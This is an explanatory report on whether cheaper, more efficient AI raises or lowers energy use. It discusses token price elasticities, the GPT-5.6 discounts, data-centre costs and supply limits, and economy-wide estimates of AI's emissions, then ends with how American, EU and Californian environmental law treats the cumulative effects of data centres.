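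Other evidence in the same paper suggests that many buyers care more about quality than price. Open-weight models cost roughly 90% less than closed models that do equally well on standard tests, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens processed through OpenRouter in December 2025. Users may value things the tests miss, such as reliability or privacy. The average price developers paid per token hardly changed in 2025, even though the price of any given level of performance fell sharply, because developers used the savings to move to better models.

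Lisk (2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.78 in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University's Stern School of Business. Individual models rarely change price, so Lisk grouped them by company and tier, such as OpenAI's flagship models, and followed 20 groups for 27 weeks. A group's average price can fall because a cheaper model joins it or because users move to cheaper models already in it. In the second case, the change in use causes the change in price. Lisk used a statistical correction for this, but it relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

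The result also depends on a guess about OpenRouter's share of the potential market. If OpenRouter handles half of it, the elasticity is 0.78, which implies that a general fall in prices and energy per token would save energy. If it handles two thirds, the elasticity is 1.10, which implies that the same fall would raise total energy use, an outcome known as backfire.

Both figures apply when only one group becomes cheaper. In Lisk's model, a 1% fall in every group's price would raise total use on OpenRouter by only about 0.1%. This is the model's price coefficient of 0.211 multiplied by the share of the market outside OpenRouter, which is guessed to be half. The result is only as reliable as that guess, but it shows how much of the 0.78 comes from users switching between groups.

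Weekly token sales tripled over the 27 weeks Lisk studied, from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion, while the prices of existing models barely changed. Cuts to posted prices therefore can't have caused much of this growth, though newer models may have been better value.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Large discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter sold Luna and Terra at half price from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI's own price cuts took effect on 30 July, bringing the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports how usage changed.

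| | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's price cut | 80% | 20% |
| Total discount from 30 July | 90% | 60% |
| Daily tokens compared with before | 13.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.1 | 1.9 |

For changes this large, the elasticity is the logarithm of the growth in use divided by the logarithm of the old price over the new one:

> Luna: ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10 = 1.14
>
> Terra: ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.88

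Allowing for the three days when both discounts were only 50% raises these to about 1.3 and 2.0.

Elasticities this large would mean strong backfire if they applied to all AI, but the comparison has serious problems. OpenAI launched both models on 9 July, so the "before" period is almost entirely the weeks when people were just discovering them, and use would have grown without a sale. When OpenRouter's discount ended, the price doubled, but people used 38% more tokens of the two models over the next six days than they had during the sale. The same calculation would then give an elasticity with the wrong sign.

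It is also hard to know how many of the tokens were new. OpenRouter says about three quarters of the market share Luna and Terra gained came from other companies, but a company can lose market share while selling more tokens. Most of the other companies did sell more, though Anthropic sold fewer.

OpenRouter's figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's share of all tokens grew 1.75-fold, from 7.1% to 12.4%, while its token count nearly doubled, so total use on OpenRouter rose by only about a tenth. If total use was 100 before the sale, Luna and Terra's combined use rose from 0.7 to about 8.6, and that of all the other models from 99.3 to about 101.

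Whether the discounts created new demand depends on how much use of those other models would have grown without the discounts. Use of Sol, which OpenAI didn't discount during this period, rose by 11%. If the rest of the market would have grown that much too, it would have reached 110, so Luna and Terra's entire gain replaced use of other models. If the rest would have grown only 2%, nearly all of the gain was new. The discounts clearly show that developers will switch to a cheaper model, but they show little about how much more AI people would use if all of it became cheaper.

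### From elasticity to energy

Suppose the price of a token and the energy it takes both fall tenfold. At an elasticity of 1.1, people use 12.6 times as many tokens, so total energy use rises by 26%. At 0.78 they use six times as many, and it falls by 40%. In general:

> new energy use ÷ old energy use = 10^(elasticity − 1)

The table's last column shows what happens if the price falls tenfold but energy per token only halves, because some of the price cut comes from competition or companies selling at a loss.

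| Elasticity | Tokens used | Energy use if energy per token falls tenfold | Energy use if energy per token halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Lisk's model, all prices falling) | 1.3 times | 0.13 times | 0.6 times |
| 0.78 (Lisk) | 6 times | 0.6 times | 3 times |
| 1.1 (Luna, and close to Demirer and colleagues) | 12.6 times | 1.26 times | 6.3 times |
| 1.9 (Terra) | 79 times | 7.9 times | 40 times |

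These estimates vary too widely to show whether cheaper AI has raised or lowered energy use. A price cut with little gain in energy efficiency can raise energy use a lot even at a low elasticity, as the last column shows. That increase would come from a price war rather than from efficiency, though people might call it a Jevons paradox.

Another test is spending, which equals price multiplied by use. If the price falls tenfold, spending changes by the same factor as energy use in the third column. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise total spending on AI by 26%. According to the IEA, the major providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year. A tenfold price cut alone could explain that only if the elasticity were about 1.7. Either the long-run response is much stronger than most short-run estimates suggest, or most of the growth has other causes, or both.

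### Electricity is a small part of the cost

The calculations so far assume that prices fall along with energy use. For some improvements they hardly fall at all, because most of the money goes on chips and buildings. Suppose an AI data centre costs 45,000 dollars for each kilowatt of power it can use, including the chips, and runs at full power for five years. At 8 cents per kWh, the electricity for that kilowatt costs:

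> 5 years × 8,760 hours × 0.08 dollars ≈ 3,500 dollars

Electricity is about 7% of the 48,500-dollar total. The share is somewhat larger at a cheaper site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's 1.1 GW data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 35 billion dollars, or about 32,000 dollars per kilowatt. At that price, electricity would be 10% of the total. The share is smaller if the machines are often idle, or if the total includes staff and model development.

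If electricity is 7% of the cost, halving electricity use per token lowers the total cost by less than 4%. Even at an elasticity of 1.1, people would use only 4% more tokens, so almost the entire saving would remain. For a small electricity saving to increase total electricity use, the elasticity would have to exceed about 14, far above any estimate for AI.

Some improvements save chip time as well as electricity. If a smaller model gives equally good answers in half the chip time, it uses half the electricity, and nearly all of the cost halves too. The table compares this with better cooling or a chip that does the same work at the same speed and price on less power, which save only electricity.

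| An improvement that halves electricity per token | Fall in cost | Energy use at elasticity 0.78 | Energy use at elasticity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves electricity only | 4% | −49% | −48% |
| Saves electricity and chip time | 50% | −14% | +7% |

Because of this difference, a rule that made data centres install better cooling would save most of the energy that engineers expect. A discovery that made models twice as fast on the same chips might save little or none, although users would get much more out of them. Most of Google's 33-fold gain probably came from improvements like this, since better chips can explain little of it.

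More efficient chips are also unlikely to have driven the growth in power use, because electricity is a small share of the cost of computing. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power each year while its computing per watt rose by a third. Even if electricity were its only cost and demand for computing had Terra's elasticity of 1.9, that improvement would have raised its power use by only about 30%.

### Better models and new uses

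Sales have kept growing even where prices were rising. *There's not enough AI*, a blog post by a technology investor, points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying that cloud providers have sold out of AI chips. Customers who pay more for a better model are responding to what it can do. Most of this growth would have happened even if older models had never become cheaper.

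Agents are the most important new use of AI. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, say that long agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate inference traffic. According to Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 700 million each. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to use $300 worth of tokens a day.

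Low prices helped make that possible. Hausfather's agents processed 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. At one dollar per million, roughly the average price of an input token on OpenRouter in 2025, those tokens would cost about $3,200 before any discount for cached text. At ten times the price, they would cost $32,000, and few people would run agents all day. Such new uses are the best argument for the Jevons reading, because day-to-day price changes can't show how much demand they add.

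But agents also needed models that could work through a long task without losing track of it. Million-token sessions would have been useless with the models of 2023, even at 2026 prices. Much of today's agent use required both lower prices and better models, so attributing a fixed percentage of the growth to each makes little sense.

Developers can also use the computing saved by a better algorithm to make AI more capable, by training a larger model or letting a model reason for longer. The average price per token on OpenRouter stayed level in 2025, while the median score of the models people used, on an index combining several tests, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The efficiency gains were very large when measured per task of fixed difficulty, but developers used much of them to produce better answers.

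### Building ahead of demand

Much of the growth in AI's energy use comes from investors' expectations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of such spending goes to training models that nobody can use yet. Companies must also order chips and power long before they know what a token will sell for.

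Efficiency influences these decisions only indirectly. A company may build more because it expects cheap AI to attract many customers, or because it fears a competitor will train a better model. The second motive doesn't depend on prices falling. If the expected customers don't come, the company will probably leave some chips idle, which cuts electricity use but doesn't undo the emissions from making them.

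### When chips or power are scarce

Elasticities apply when companies can supply as much as customers want at the going price, but in 2026 they often couldn't. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens that the world's chips could produce was growing only 3.4-fold. It called these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models in use are. But if demand is growing that much faster than supply, other customers are waiting to use any capacity that an efficiency gain frees.

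The effect on energy then depends on what is scarce. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, says power is increasingly the limit. If it is, a 100 MW site will use about 100 MW however efficient its chips are, and doubling the number of agents it can run per megawatt doubles the work it does. The extra work cancels all of the expected energy saving, a rebound of 100%, but total energy use doesn't rise.

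If chips are the limit and the site has power to spare, better software doesn't reduce energy use, because the chips stay just as busy and serve more people. A chip that draws less power does save energy, since the company can't buy more chips to use the power saved. So a lower-power chip can save energy in a year when chips are scarce, but not in a year when grid connections are.

During a shortage, the growth of AI's energy use depends more on how fast factories and power companies can expand than on the price of tokens. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because chips' energy efficiency improves by about a third a year, the power needed to run each year's new chips nearly doubles annually.

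Over several years, better efficiency might speed up that expansion. If a site can run twice as many agents per megawatt and the price per agent falls by less than half, its owner earns more per megawatt. The owner can then pay more for turbines, transformers and grid connections, and has a stronger reason to build another site. Jevons described the same process with blast furnaces. If competition halves the price, revenue per megawatt stays the same and this reason to build disappears.

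## Should energy saved or added elsewhere in the economy count?

Energy that AI saves or adds outside data centres should count in any estimate of how AI changes the world's total emissions, but it is the least certain part of the calculation. The main estimates, some of savings and some of increases, are larger than data centres' own energy use, and nearly all describe what might happen by 2035 or later.

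### The case for looking beyond data centres

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) argues that counting only AI's direct impacts, such as electricity, water and discarded hardware, misstates its climate footprint. AI also changes what people buy, how they travel and what companies produce. The paper sorts these indirect effects into types, most of which come from older research on digital technology.

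| Type of effect | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A digital product replaces a physical one | Navigation apps replace paper maps |
| Space and scale | Production moves or grows | Huge data centres replace small server rooms |
| Economic rebound | Lower costs or new features lead to more buying | People replace working phones to get AI features |
| Economy-wide change | Whole industries adjust | Technology companies' power contracts help finance wind and solar farms |
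| Induction | AI leads people to consume more | Targeted advertising |
| Time rebound | People spend saved time on something else | Robot vacuum cleaners free time for shopping or travel |
| Policy | Governments compete over AI | Subsidised chip factories use water in dry regions |

The list is useful because it includes effects in both directions, but it doesn't show how large any of them are. Its evidence is a set of separate cases. The best one for AI is a Google study, which found that AI-assisted navigation in Google Maps cut emissions by an average of 3.4%. Substitution can also increase emissions. In a case unrelated to AI, making a Kindle was found to cause as much CO2 as 115 printed books, so a reader who would have bought only 20 books adds emissions by switching.

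Luccioni and colleagues do not measure the effect for advertising, which may matter most. They report that Amazon's recommendation tool generates almost a third of its sales, but many of those customers would have bought something anyway. They also cite Nvidia's rising chip shipments as an example of rebound, although shipments could have risen for other reasons. They do acknowledge that companies keep the necessary data secret and that the Jevons paradox oversimplifies how technologies spread.

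Their strongest case is about oil. Microsoft employees estimated that a contract to help Exxon Mobil produce another 50,000 barrels a day with AI could cause more than six times the emissions that Microsoft planned to remove from the air that year. At 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per barrel, burning the oil would emit about 7.8 million tonnes a year. The net effect is smaller because extra oil lowers the world price slightly and other producers then pump less. With the elasticities given earlier for oil, 0.4 for demand and 1 for supply, world consumption rises by only 29% of the extra output, so net emissions rise by about 2.2 million tonnes a year. That is still more than the 1.5 million tonnes a year from ten billion chat prompts a day, at 1 Wh per prompt and 400 g of CO2 per kWh. But Exxon might have raised its output with ordinary software, which would make AI's share smaller.

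### Four estimates of the total

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as adjusting industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules (EJ) by 2035, or 3% of the energy the world's final users consume. That is roughly 3,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), more than seven times what data centres used in 2025. This comparison favours AI because the saving includes fuels burned directly, and generating 1 TWh of electricity from gas takes about 2 TWh of gas. The IEA separately estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. If both percentages refer to the same total, that growth would add 4 to 17 EJ, which could cancel anywhere from a third of the potential saving to more than all of it.

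He and colleagues estimated AI's net effect on energy use in American commercial buildings, industry and commercial transport. They found that energy use would rise by 2.16 quadrillion British thermal units (Q) a year, or about 630 TWh, if businesses fully adopt AI. This is well over twice what American data centres used in 2025. Commercial buildings would save 0.22 Q, while industry would use 1.25 Q more and transport 1.12 Q more.

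Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In their modest case, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did and adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100. In their extreme case, AI resembles a new industrial revolution and adds 0.8°C.

| Estimate | Method | Baseline | Main assumption | Result |
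|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, savings | Scales up documented uses | Energy use without those applications | Companies overcome the barriers to using them | 13 EJ less in 2035 |
| IEA, growth | Models productivity gains task by task | Trends without an AI boost to growth | Growth is mostly in services and rich countries, where it takes less energy | 1 to 4% more in 2035 |
| He and colleagues | Match tasks AI could do to each sector's energy use | American energy surveys from 2018 and 2021 | Lower costs greatly increase activity in industry and transport | 2.3 EJ more a year (range 0.5 to 4.3) |
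| Ye and colleagues | Add AI to a climate-economy model | The same world without AI | Climate policy stays weak | 14 or 49 billion tonnes more CO2 in 2100 |

The rows don't add up to a total. They cover different places and years, and some of them overlap.

### What the increases depend on

He and colleagues multiply the energy that AI could affect by the combined change in efficiency and activity:

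> change in energy = exposed energy × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + extra activity) − 1]

In American industry, tasks that AI could do or assist with correspond to 4.5 Q of energy. Their central values imply an efficiency gain of about 18% and 51% more activity:

> 4.5 × [0.82 × 1.51 − 1] ≈ 1.1 Q more

Their published figure is slightly higher because it comes from 10,000 random draws across the range of each input.

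The 51% growth in activity includes a multiplier of 2 for how strongly industrial customers respond to lower costs. For commercial buildings the multiplier is 0.5, because cheaper heating or scheduling doesn't make a company want much more office space. If industry's multiplier were also 0.5, activity would grow only 13% and industry would save about 0.3 Q. Whether the result is a saving or an increase therefore depends on a judgement about demand. He et al. acknowledge this, and they had to base that judgement on studies of subjects such as older factories and ride-hailing because nobody has measured rebound from AI in these sectors.

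Their definition of rebound also raises their total. Their main calculation treats a 55% rebound as 55% more activity. Under the usual definition, a 55% rebound means only 37% more activity when efficiency improves by 40%, which halves their total to 1.08 Q. However, they leave out entirely new activities, which could add energy use. They also assume full adoption, although AI currently covers only about 1% of the work in industry and transport.

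Ye and colleagues' result depends heavily on climate policy. In their modest case, AI adds 12.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2100 through economic growth and 9.9 billion through computing, while its applications save about 8 billion. The computing emissions are 28 times what the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035. They result from decades of investment in AI under a carbon price that starts at about 6 dollars a tonne and rises slowly. To cancel the increase, AI's applications would have to cut emissions per dollar of world output by about 28%, or by 90% in the extreme case.

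Ye and colleagues also weigh the climate damage against the benefits of growth. With weak climate policy, the damage offsets about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest case and a quarter in the extreme one. With the model's optimal carbon tax, it offsets less than 4% in either case. The IEA similarly finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

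### Why a potential saving can't be subtracted from actual use

Data centres have already used their 485 TWh, while the IEA's 3,600 TWh saving depends on companies doing things that most of them haven't done yet. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that AI will save seven times the energy it uses. The energy companies the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI, and scattered data and privacy concerns also limit its use.

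Even a successful project saves only the difference from what would have happened without AI. A factory that installs an AI control system might otherwise have bought a conventional one and made half the same saving. Rebound can then reduce the saving further. A fairer estimate is:

> net saving = potential × uptake × share due to AI × (1 − rebound) − energy the AI uses

Suppose companies achieve half of the 13 EJ saving, AI is responsible for all of it, and the rebound is 58%, the average that Brockway and colleagues found in models of whole economies. If the IEA's figure doesn't already allow for rebound, the saving falls to 2.7 EJ, or about 760 TWh. That is about a fifth of the 13 EJ, but still more than the 465 TWh that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use in 2030. If conventional software would have achieved half of the saving anyway, AI saves only about 380 TWh, which is less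 than those data centres use, so it increases energy use overall.

This result also can't simply be combined with the IEA's growth estimate. An economy-wide rebound already includes some of the growth that follows when production gets cheaper, so adding the full 1 to 4% would count some energy twice.

### Does AI emit less than a human writer?

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, estimated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e per page than a human writer. They started with an American's annual footprint of 15 tonnes, which is 1.7 kg an hour. At 300 words an hour, a speed they take from Mark Twain, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes:

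> 15,000,000 g ÷ 8,760 hours × 0.83 hours ≈ 1,400 g per page

For ChatGPT, they assumed that OpenAI retrained the model every month, emitting 552 tonnes each time, and that the model answered 300 million queries in that month. They added 0.38 g for running each query:

> 552,000,000 g ÷ 300,000,000 + 0.38 g ≈ 2.2 g per page

These figures give a ratio of about 640. Tomlinson and colleagues report 1,100, which doesn't follow from their published inputs, but the gap would be huge either way.

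The main problem is that the writer's 1,400 g includes food, heating, flights and everything else in the writer's life. When ChatGPT writes the page, the writer still eats and heats the house. Sasha Luccioni told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that researchers can't assign a person's whole footprint to their profession.

*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) defends the method, arguing that employing someone means "renting a portion of that person's life" and that a salary pays for much more than the calories an employee burns while typing. This attributional method can divide existing emissions among the things people produce, but it doesn't show what would change if AI wrote the page.

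The table shows how the result depends on what actually stops. It uses Tomlinson and colleagues' figure for ChatGPT and a carbon intensity of about 430 g/kWh, implied by their laptop figure.

| What happens during the 50 minutes that AI saves | Emissions avoided | Net effect of using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All the writer's emissions stop | 1,400 g | 1,400 g less |
| The writer turns off a 75-watt laptop | 27 g | 25 g less |
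| The writer turns off a 4-watt laptop | 1.5 g | 0.7 g more |
| The writer keeps working on the laptop | 0 g | 2.2 g more |

Only the first row gives the famous result, and the situation in that row doesn't happen. If the writer used some of the saved time to drive one mile in the gas-guzzler from the earlier example, that would add about 560 g. A company that needed fewer writers might avoid some commuting and office heating, which would be a real saving, but the writers would still emit elsewhere.

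In *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025), Cheung, Kaul and colleagues made roughly the third row's comparison for programming and got the opposite result. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, twelve problems from programming contests and let it correct its mistakes with human hints. On average, using GPT-4 emitted about 33 times as much carbon as programming by hand. They counted the programmer's laptop at 4 watts, which is low, and left out emissions from the rest of the programmer's life. They also assumed that each query took 11 Wh including training, about 35 times the later estimates for a typical chat message. At 0.3 Wh per query, the two methods would emit roughly the same amount, although coding queries can take more energy than ordinary chat.

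Tomlinson knows how much the comparison matters. In a 2023 article from UC Irvine, his university, he called AI "a train wreck" compared with a word processor, but said it does the job of a human collaborator. People who repeat his numbers often leave this out. Whittle's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites the ratio of 1,500 to show that AI can be more efficient than people, without mentioning that the human figure covers the writer's whole life.

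People also produce more pages when pages are cheaper. If turning off a 75-watt laptop avoids 27 g and an AI page emits 2.2 g, the saving disappears once people generate about twelve AI pages for each human page they replace. Ren and colleagues put the cost of a 500-word page at $12.08 for an American on the minimum wage and $0.08 for ChatGPT. At that 150-fold price difference, even a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 would lead people to produce about twelve times as many pages. The real price falls less, because someone still has to write the prompt and check the result. Ren and colleagues think AI is unlikely to simply replace human work and expect it to increase the amount of content.

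### Counting gains and losses by the same rules

This example of a delivery company shows how to avoid these errors. Suppose its vans use 100 GWh of fuel a year and AI route planning cuts that by 8%. UPS measured about the same saving from its route-planning software, according to He and colleagues. Without AI, the company would have saved 3% by updating its old software, so AI's contribution is 5 GWh. Cheaper delivery then brings in 2% more orders, and delivering them takes another 1.8 GWh. If the AI system uses 0.2 GWh, the net saving from AI is about 3 GWh rather than the initial 8 GWh.

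The calculation measures both the fuel saved and the extra deliveries against the same counterfactual, a year with the updated old software. People often switch between counterfactuals to suit their argument. An AI company might measure its savings against a world with no software, while dismissing the emissions from AI-assisted drilling because the oil company would have drilled anyway. A critic can make the reverse mistake by blaming AI for every extra online order and assuming that ordinary software would have planned the routes just as well.

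The route planner's saving should also be credited only to the route planner, not to a video generator or a chatbot, because the company could use the route planner without them. Many of the best-documented savings come from specialised systems that predate ChatGPT, while much of the new data-centre construction is for large general-purpose models. A model developer could claim part of the saving if it could show that its research had made the route planner possible, but it would also have to accept a share of the emissions when the same research helped an oil company.

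Rebound has to be counted for energy savings elsewhere in the economy as well as for AI's own electricity use. Anyone who argues that efficient chips lead to more computing has to accept that efficient vans may lead to more deliveries. A company that counts the fuel its route planner saves also has to count the extra driving that cheaper delivery brings.

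## How do environmental law and planning treat many small contributions?

Regulators usually deal with small contributions by adding up everything that affects the same river, air or power grid and comparing the total with what it can handle. This method suits local harm but works badly for climate change, because almost any single project is a tiny share of the world's emissions. Courts in climate cases have mostly refused to accept smallness as an excuse. In the United States, federal agencies have had much less duty to add up effects since 2025, although some states still require it.

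### The tyranny of small decisions

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn used the phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" for cases where many small choices produce a result that nobody chose. His example was Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep them, but each had only decided whether to make the next journey by car, plane or bus, and nobody had asked them whether the town should have a railway.

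*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applied the idea to nature. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970 because landowners and officials converted hundreds of small plots, one at a time. The Florida Everglades dried out as people kept adding canals, roads and wells. Odum wanted higher levels of government to decide on the total, but admitted that they often leave such decisions to lower levels by default. Politicians find it easier to rule on one piece of land than on a region.

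The problem Kahn describes arises only when people would reject the total if asked. A large total doesn't prove that they would. Small decisions also gave the world billions of mobile phones, which most people would probably have voted for. Odum's belief that the public would have saved the marshes is a guess.

Kahn's idea fits data-centre permits better than it fits prompts. One company and a few officials decide whether to build a large data centre, and they know about it years in advance. But each county or utility rules only on its own site, and nobody rules on the total electricity use of the world's data centres, which the IEA expects to reach 950 TWh in 2030.

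### Adding up the effects on one place

Cumulative effects assessment is the planners' answer to Kahn's problem. The standard American description is the Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a non-binding handbook from the White House office that advises on environmental reviews. An ordinary assessment starts from the project and asks what it will do. A cumulative one starts from the thing at risk, such as a fishery or a town's air, and asks how much more it can bear. The handbook's eleven steps come down to five:

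1. Choose the resource that matters. The handbook tells assessors to "count what counts" instead of listing every possible effect.
2. Set boundaries in space and time. A river basin is usually a better boundary than a county line, since pollution doesn't stop at the county line.
3. Find the threshold beyond which the resource deteriorates. If nobody knows it, use a legal standard or an official goal.
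4. Add up the effects of past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever is responsible for them.
5. Judge the new project against the room that is left, then change it if necessary and monitor the results.

Suppose a company wants to build a 30 MW data centre that would evaporate 0.3 million cubic metres of water a year, at Google's average rate of 1.15 litres per kWh. The water would come from an aquifer that rain refills at 10 million cubic metres a year, and this refill rate is the threshold.

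| | Water use (million m³ a year) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Existing farms, homes and factories | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Approved projects not yet built | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Other projects likely to go ahead | 0.7 | 10.2 |
| The data centre | 0.3 | 10.5 |

The data centre would use 3% of the water that refills the aquifer, which an assessor reviewing only this project would call minor. If the assessor counts existing and approved projects, as EU law requires, the total with the data centre is 9.8 million, just under the threshold. If the assessor also counts foreseeable projects, as American federal rules required for most of the years from 1978 to 2025, the total is 10.5 million and the aquifer shrinks. Many lawsuits are therefore about which projects to count.

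Adding up all the withdrawals from an aquifer doesn't determine who should use less. The limit constrains a new data centre because it came last, although a cubic metre pumped by an old farm drains the aquifer just as much. Officials could refuse permission, or require the company to use treated waste water or a cooling system that needs less water but more electricity.

Effects don't always simply add up, so the handbook distinguishes additive effects from interactive ones. For example, fertiliser and warm water entering the same river can together cause a bigger algal bloom than the two would cause separately.

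American agencies often assessed cumulative effects badly even when they were required to. The handbook cites a study of 89 short federal assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies were then writing about 45,000 short assessments a year and only 450 full ones, so the smallest projects, whose effects most need to be added up, got the least scrutiny.

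A project's share of total pollution can be the wrong test of whether its contribution is significant. In 1990 a California appeals court considered a coal-burning power plant in Hanford, in a region with serious ozone pollution. The city's review had called the plant's emissions insignificant because they were small next to the region's. The court rejected this reasoning because the dirtier the air was, the more a new plant could emit and still be called insignificant. The same objection applies to defending a data centre on the grounds that its emissions are small next to those of a polluted city.

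### What American federal law still requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve, build or fund a project. They can still approve a harmful project after studying it. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued rules for these studies. Its definition of cumulative impact, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Cumulative impact*, 2010), covered actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant", no matter which agency or person carried them out.

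According to Paterson's *After Cumulative Effects* (2026), the first Trump administration repealed that definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA rules, with effect from April. It made the withdrawal final in January 2026 with *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The Council concluded that it had no power to bind other agencies because President Trump had revoked a 1977 order that told it to issue rules. This official reason was unrelated to whether small effects add up.

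NEPA is still in force, but each agency now follows its own procedures. Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that, under the Council's September 2025 guidance, agencies need only consider the "proposed action at hand".

The Supreme Court narrowed the reviews further in May 2025, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for leaving out the effects of drilling for and refining the extra oil (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that an agency need not study separate projects that it doesn't regulate, even if they are foreseeable, and that judges should defer to the agency on where one project ends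 and another begins.

Paterson argues that this replaces the test of whether an effect is foreseeable with a test of whether the agency regulates its cause. That describes the railway ruling well. In September 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington dropped its requirement that regulators count emissions from burning the gas that a new pipeline carries. An agency reviewing a gas pipeline to a data centre could now probably leave out emissions from the data centre's turbines and from other data centres nearby.

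But the Court didn't rule directly on cumulative effects, so Paterson goes too far in treating the ruling as the end of cumulative assessment. According to Kranz and Perls, agencies may still have to study a project's own pollution that drifts downwind or flows downstream. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) points to another exception, for projects so closely linked in time and place that they amount to a single project.

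The law firm WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) examined dozens of lower-court decisions since that ruling and found that agencies won more than 80% of them. Agencies were still vulnerable on cumulative effects, and could lose if they ignored an obviously adjacent project or skipped the analysis. WilmerHale expects that risk to fade, because most of these cases involved reviews written under the old rules.

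The Supreme Court assumed that other authorities would review the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls call this assumption a myth. Some of those projects may need no review. Most federal pollution laws also deal with one source and one pollutant at a time, so a neighbourhood with ten legal sources of pollution may have no regulator who looks at all ten.

A year earlier, the UK Supreme Court took a broader view in Finch v Surrey County Council (2024). It held that a council approving oil wells had to assess the emissions from burning the oil, because someone was bound to burn it. That argument is weaker for a power line to a data centre, because the emissions depend on which power stations supply the electricity.

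### Dividing one project into small ones

A developer can make a large project look small by applying for permission one part at a time. The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires a full assessment of projects likely to have significant effects. When officials decide whether a smaller project needs an assessment, they must consider how its effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects.

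In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which required environmental assessments of peat extraction only on sites above a certain size. No peat project had ever needed one, although companies had industrialised extraction on many smaller sites. The Court held that governments can't let developers escape the EU's environmental assessment directive by splitting projects. It applied the same principle in 2008 to roadworks on Madrid's M-30 ring road, which the city had divided into separate schemes. The principle helps with data-centre campuses that a company builds in phases, but it helps less when five unrelated companies build next to one another, because each site is then a separate project. Officials still have to consider combined effects, but they only have to count sites that already exist or have permission.

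Project splitting also decided a Californian case in 2026. Imperial County had approved a merger of building plots that cleared the way for a 330 MW AI data centre covering nearly a million square feet. *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that Judge L. Brooks Anderholt found the county had illegally shielded the project from review under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), the state's counterpart to NEPA. The county had treated individual permits as ministerial, meaning that officials must issue them to anyone who meets fixed rules. *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review* (Dodd, 2026) states that the judge required one report on the whole complex. *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes him as saying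 that before classifying permits, "the agency must identify the CEQA project".

A similar dispute stopped a data centre on federal land in Nevada. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that officials had approved it using a review written for a solar power plant. An appeals board inside the Interior Department suspended the approval because environmental groups were likely to show that relying on that review broke NEPA. The data centre, planned for a site near Boulder City, would be the first on federal land, according to *Federal judge halts data center construction on Nevada public land* (Solis, 2026). So NEPA can still stop a project after Seven County, at least when officials haven't studied the project itself.

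A Minnesota court found that the environmental review of a proposed data centre in Faribault broke the law, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Data Centers*. The group has filed several such lawsuits, arguing that developers and cities failed to study even common effects.

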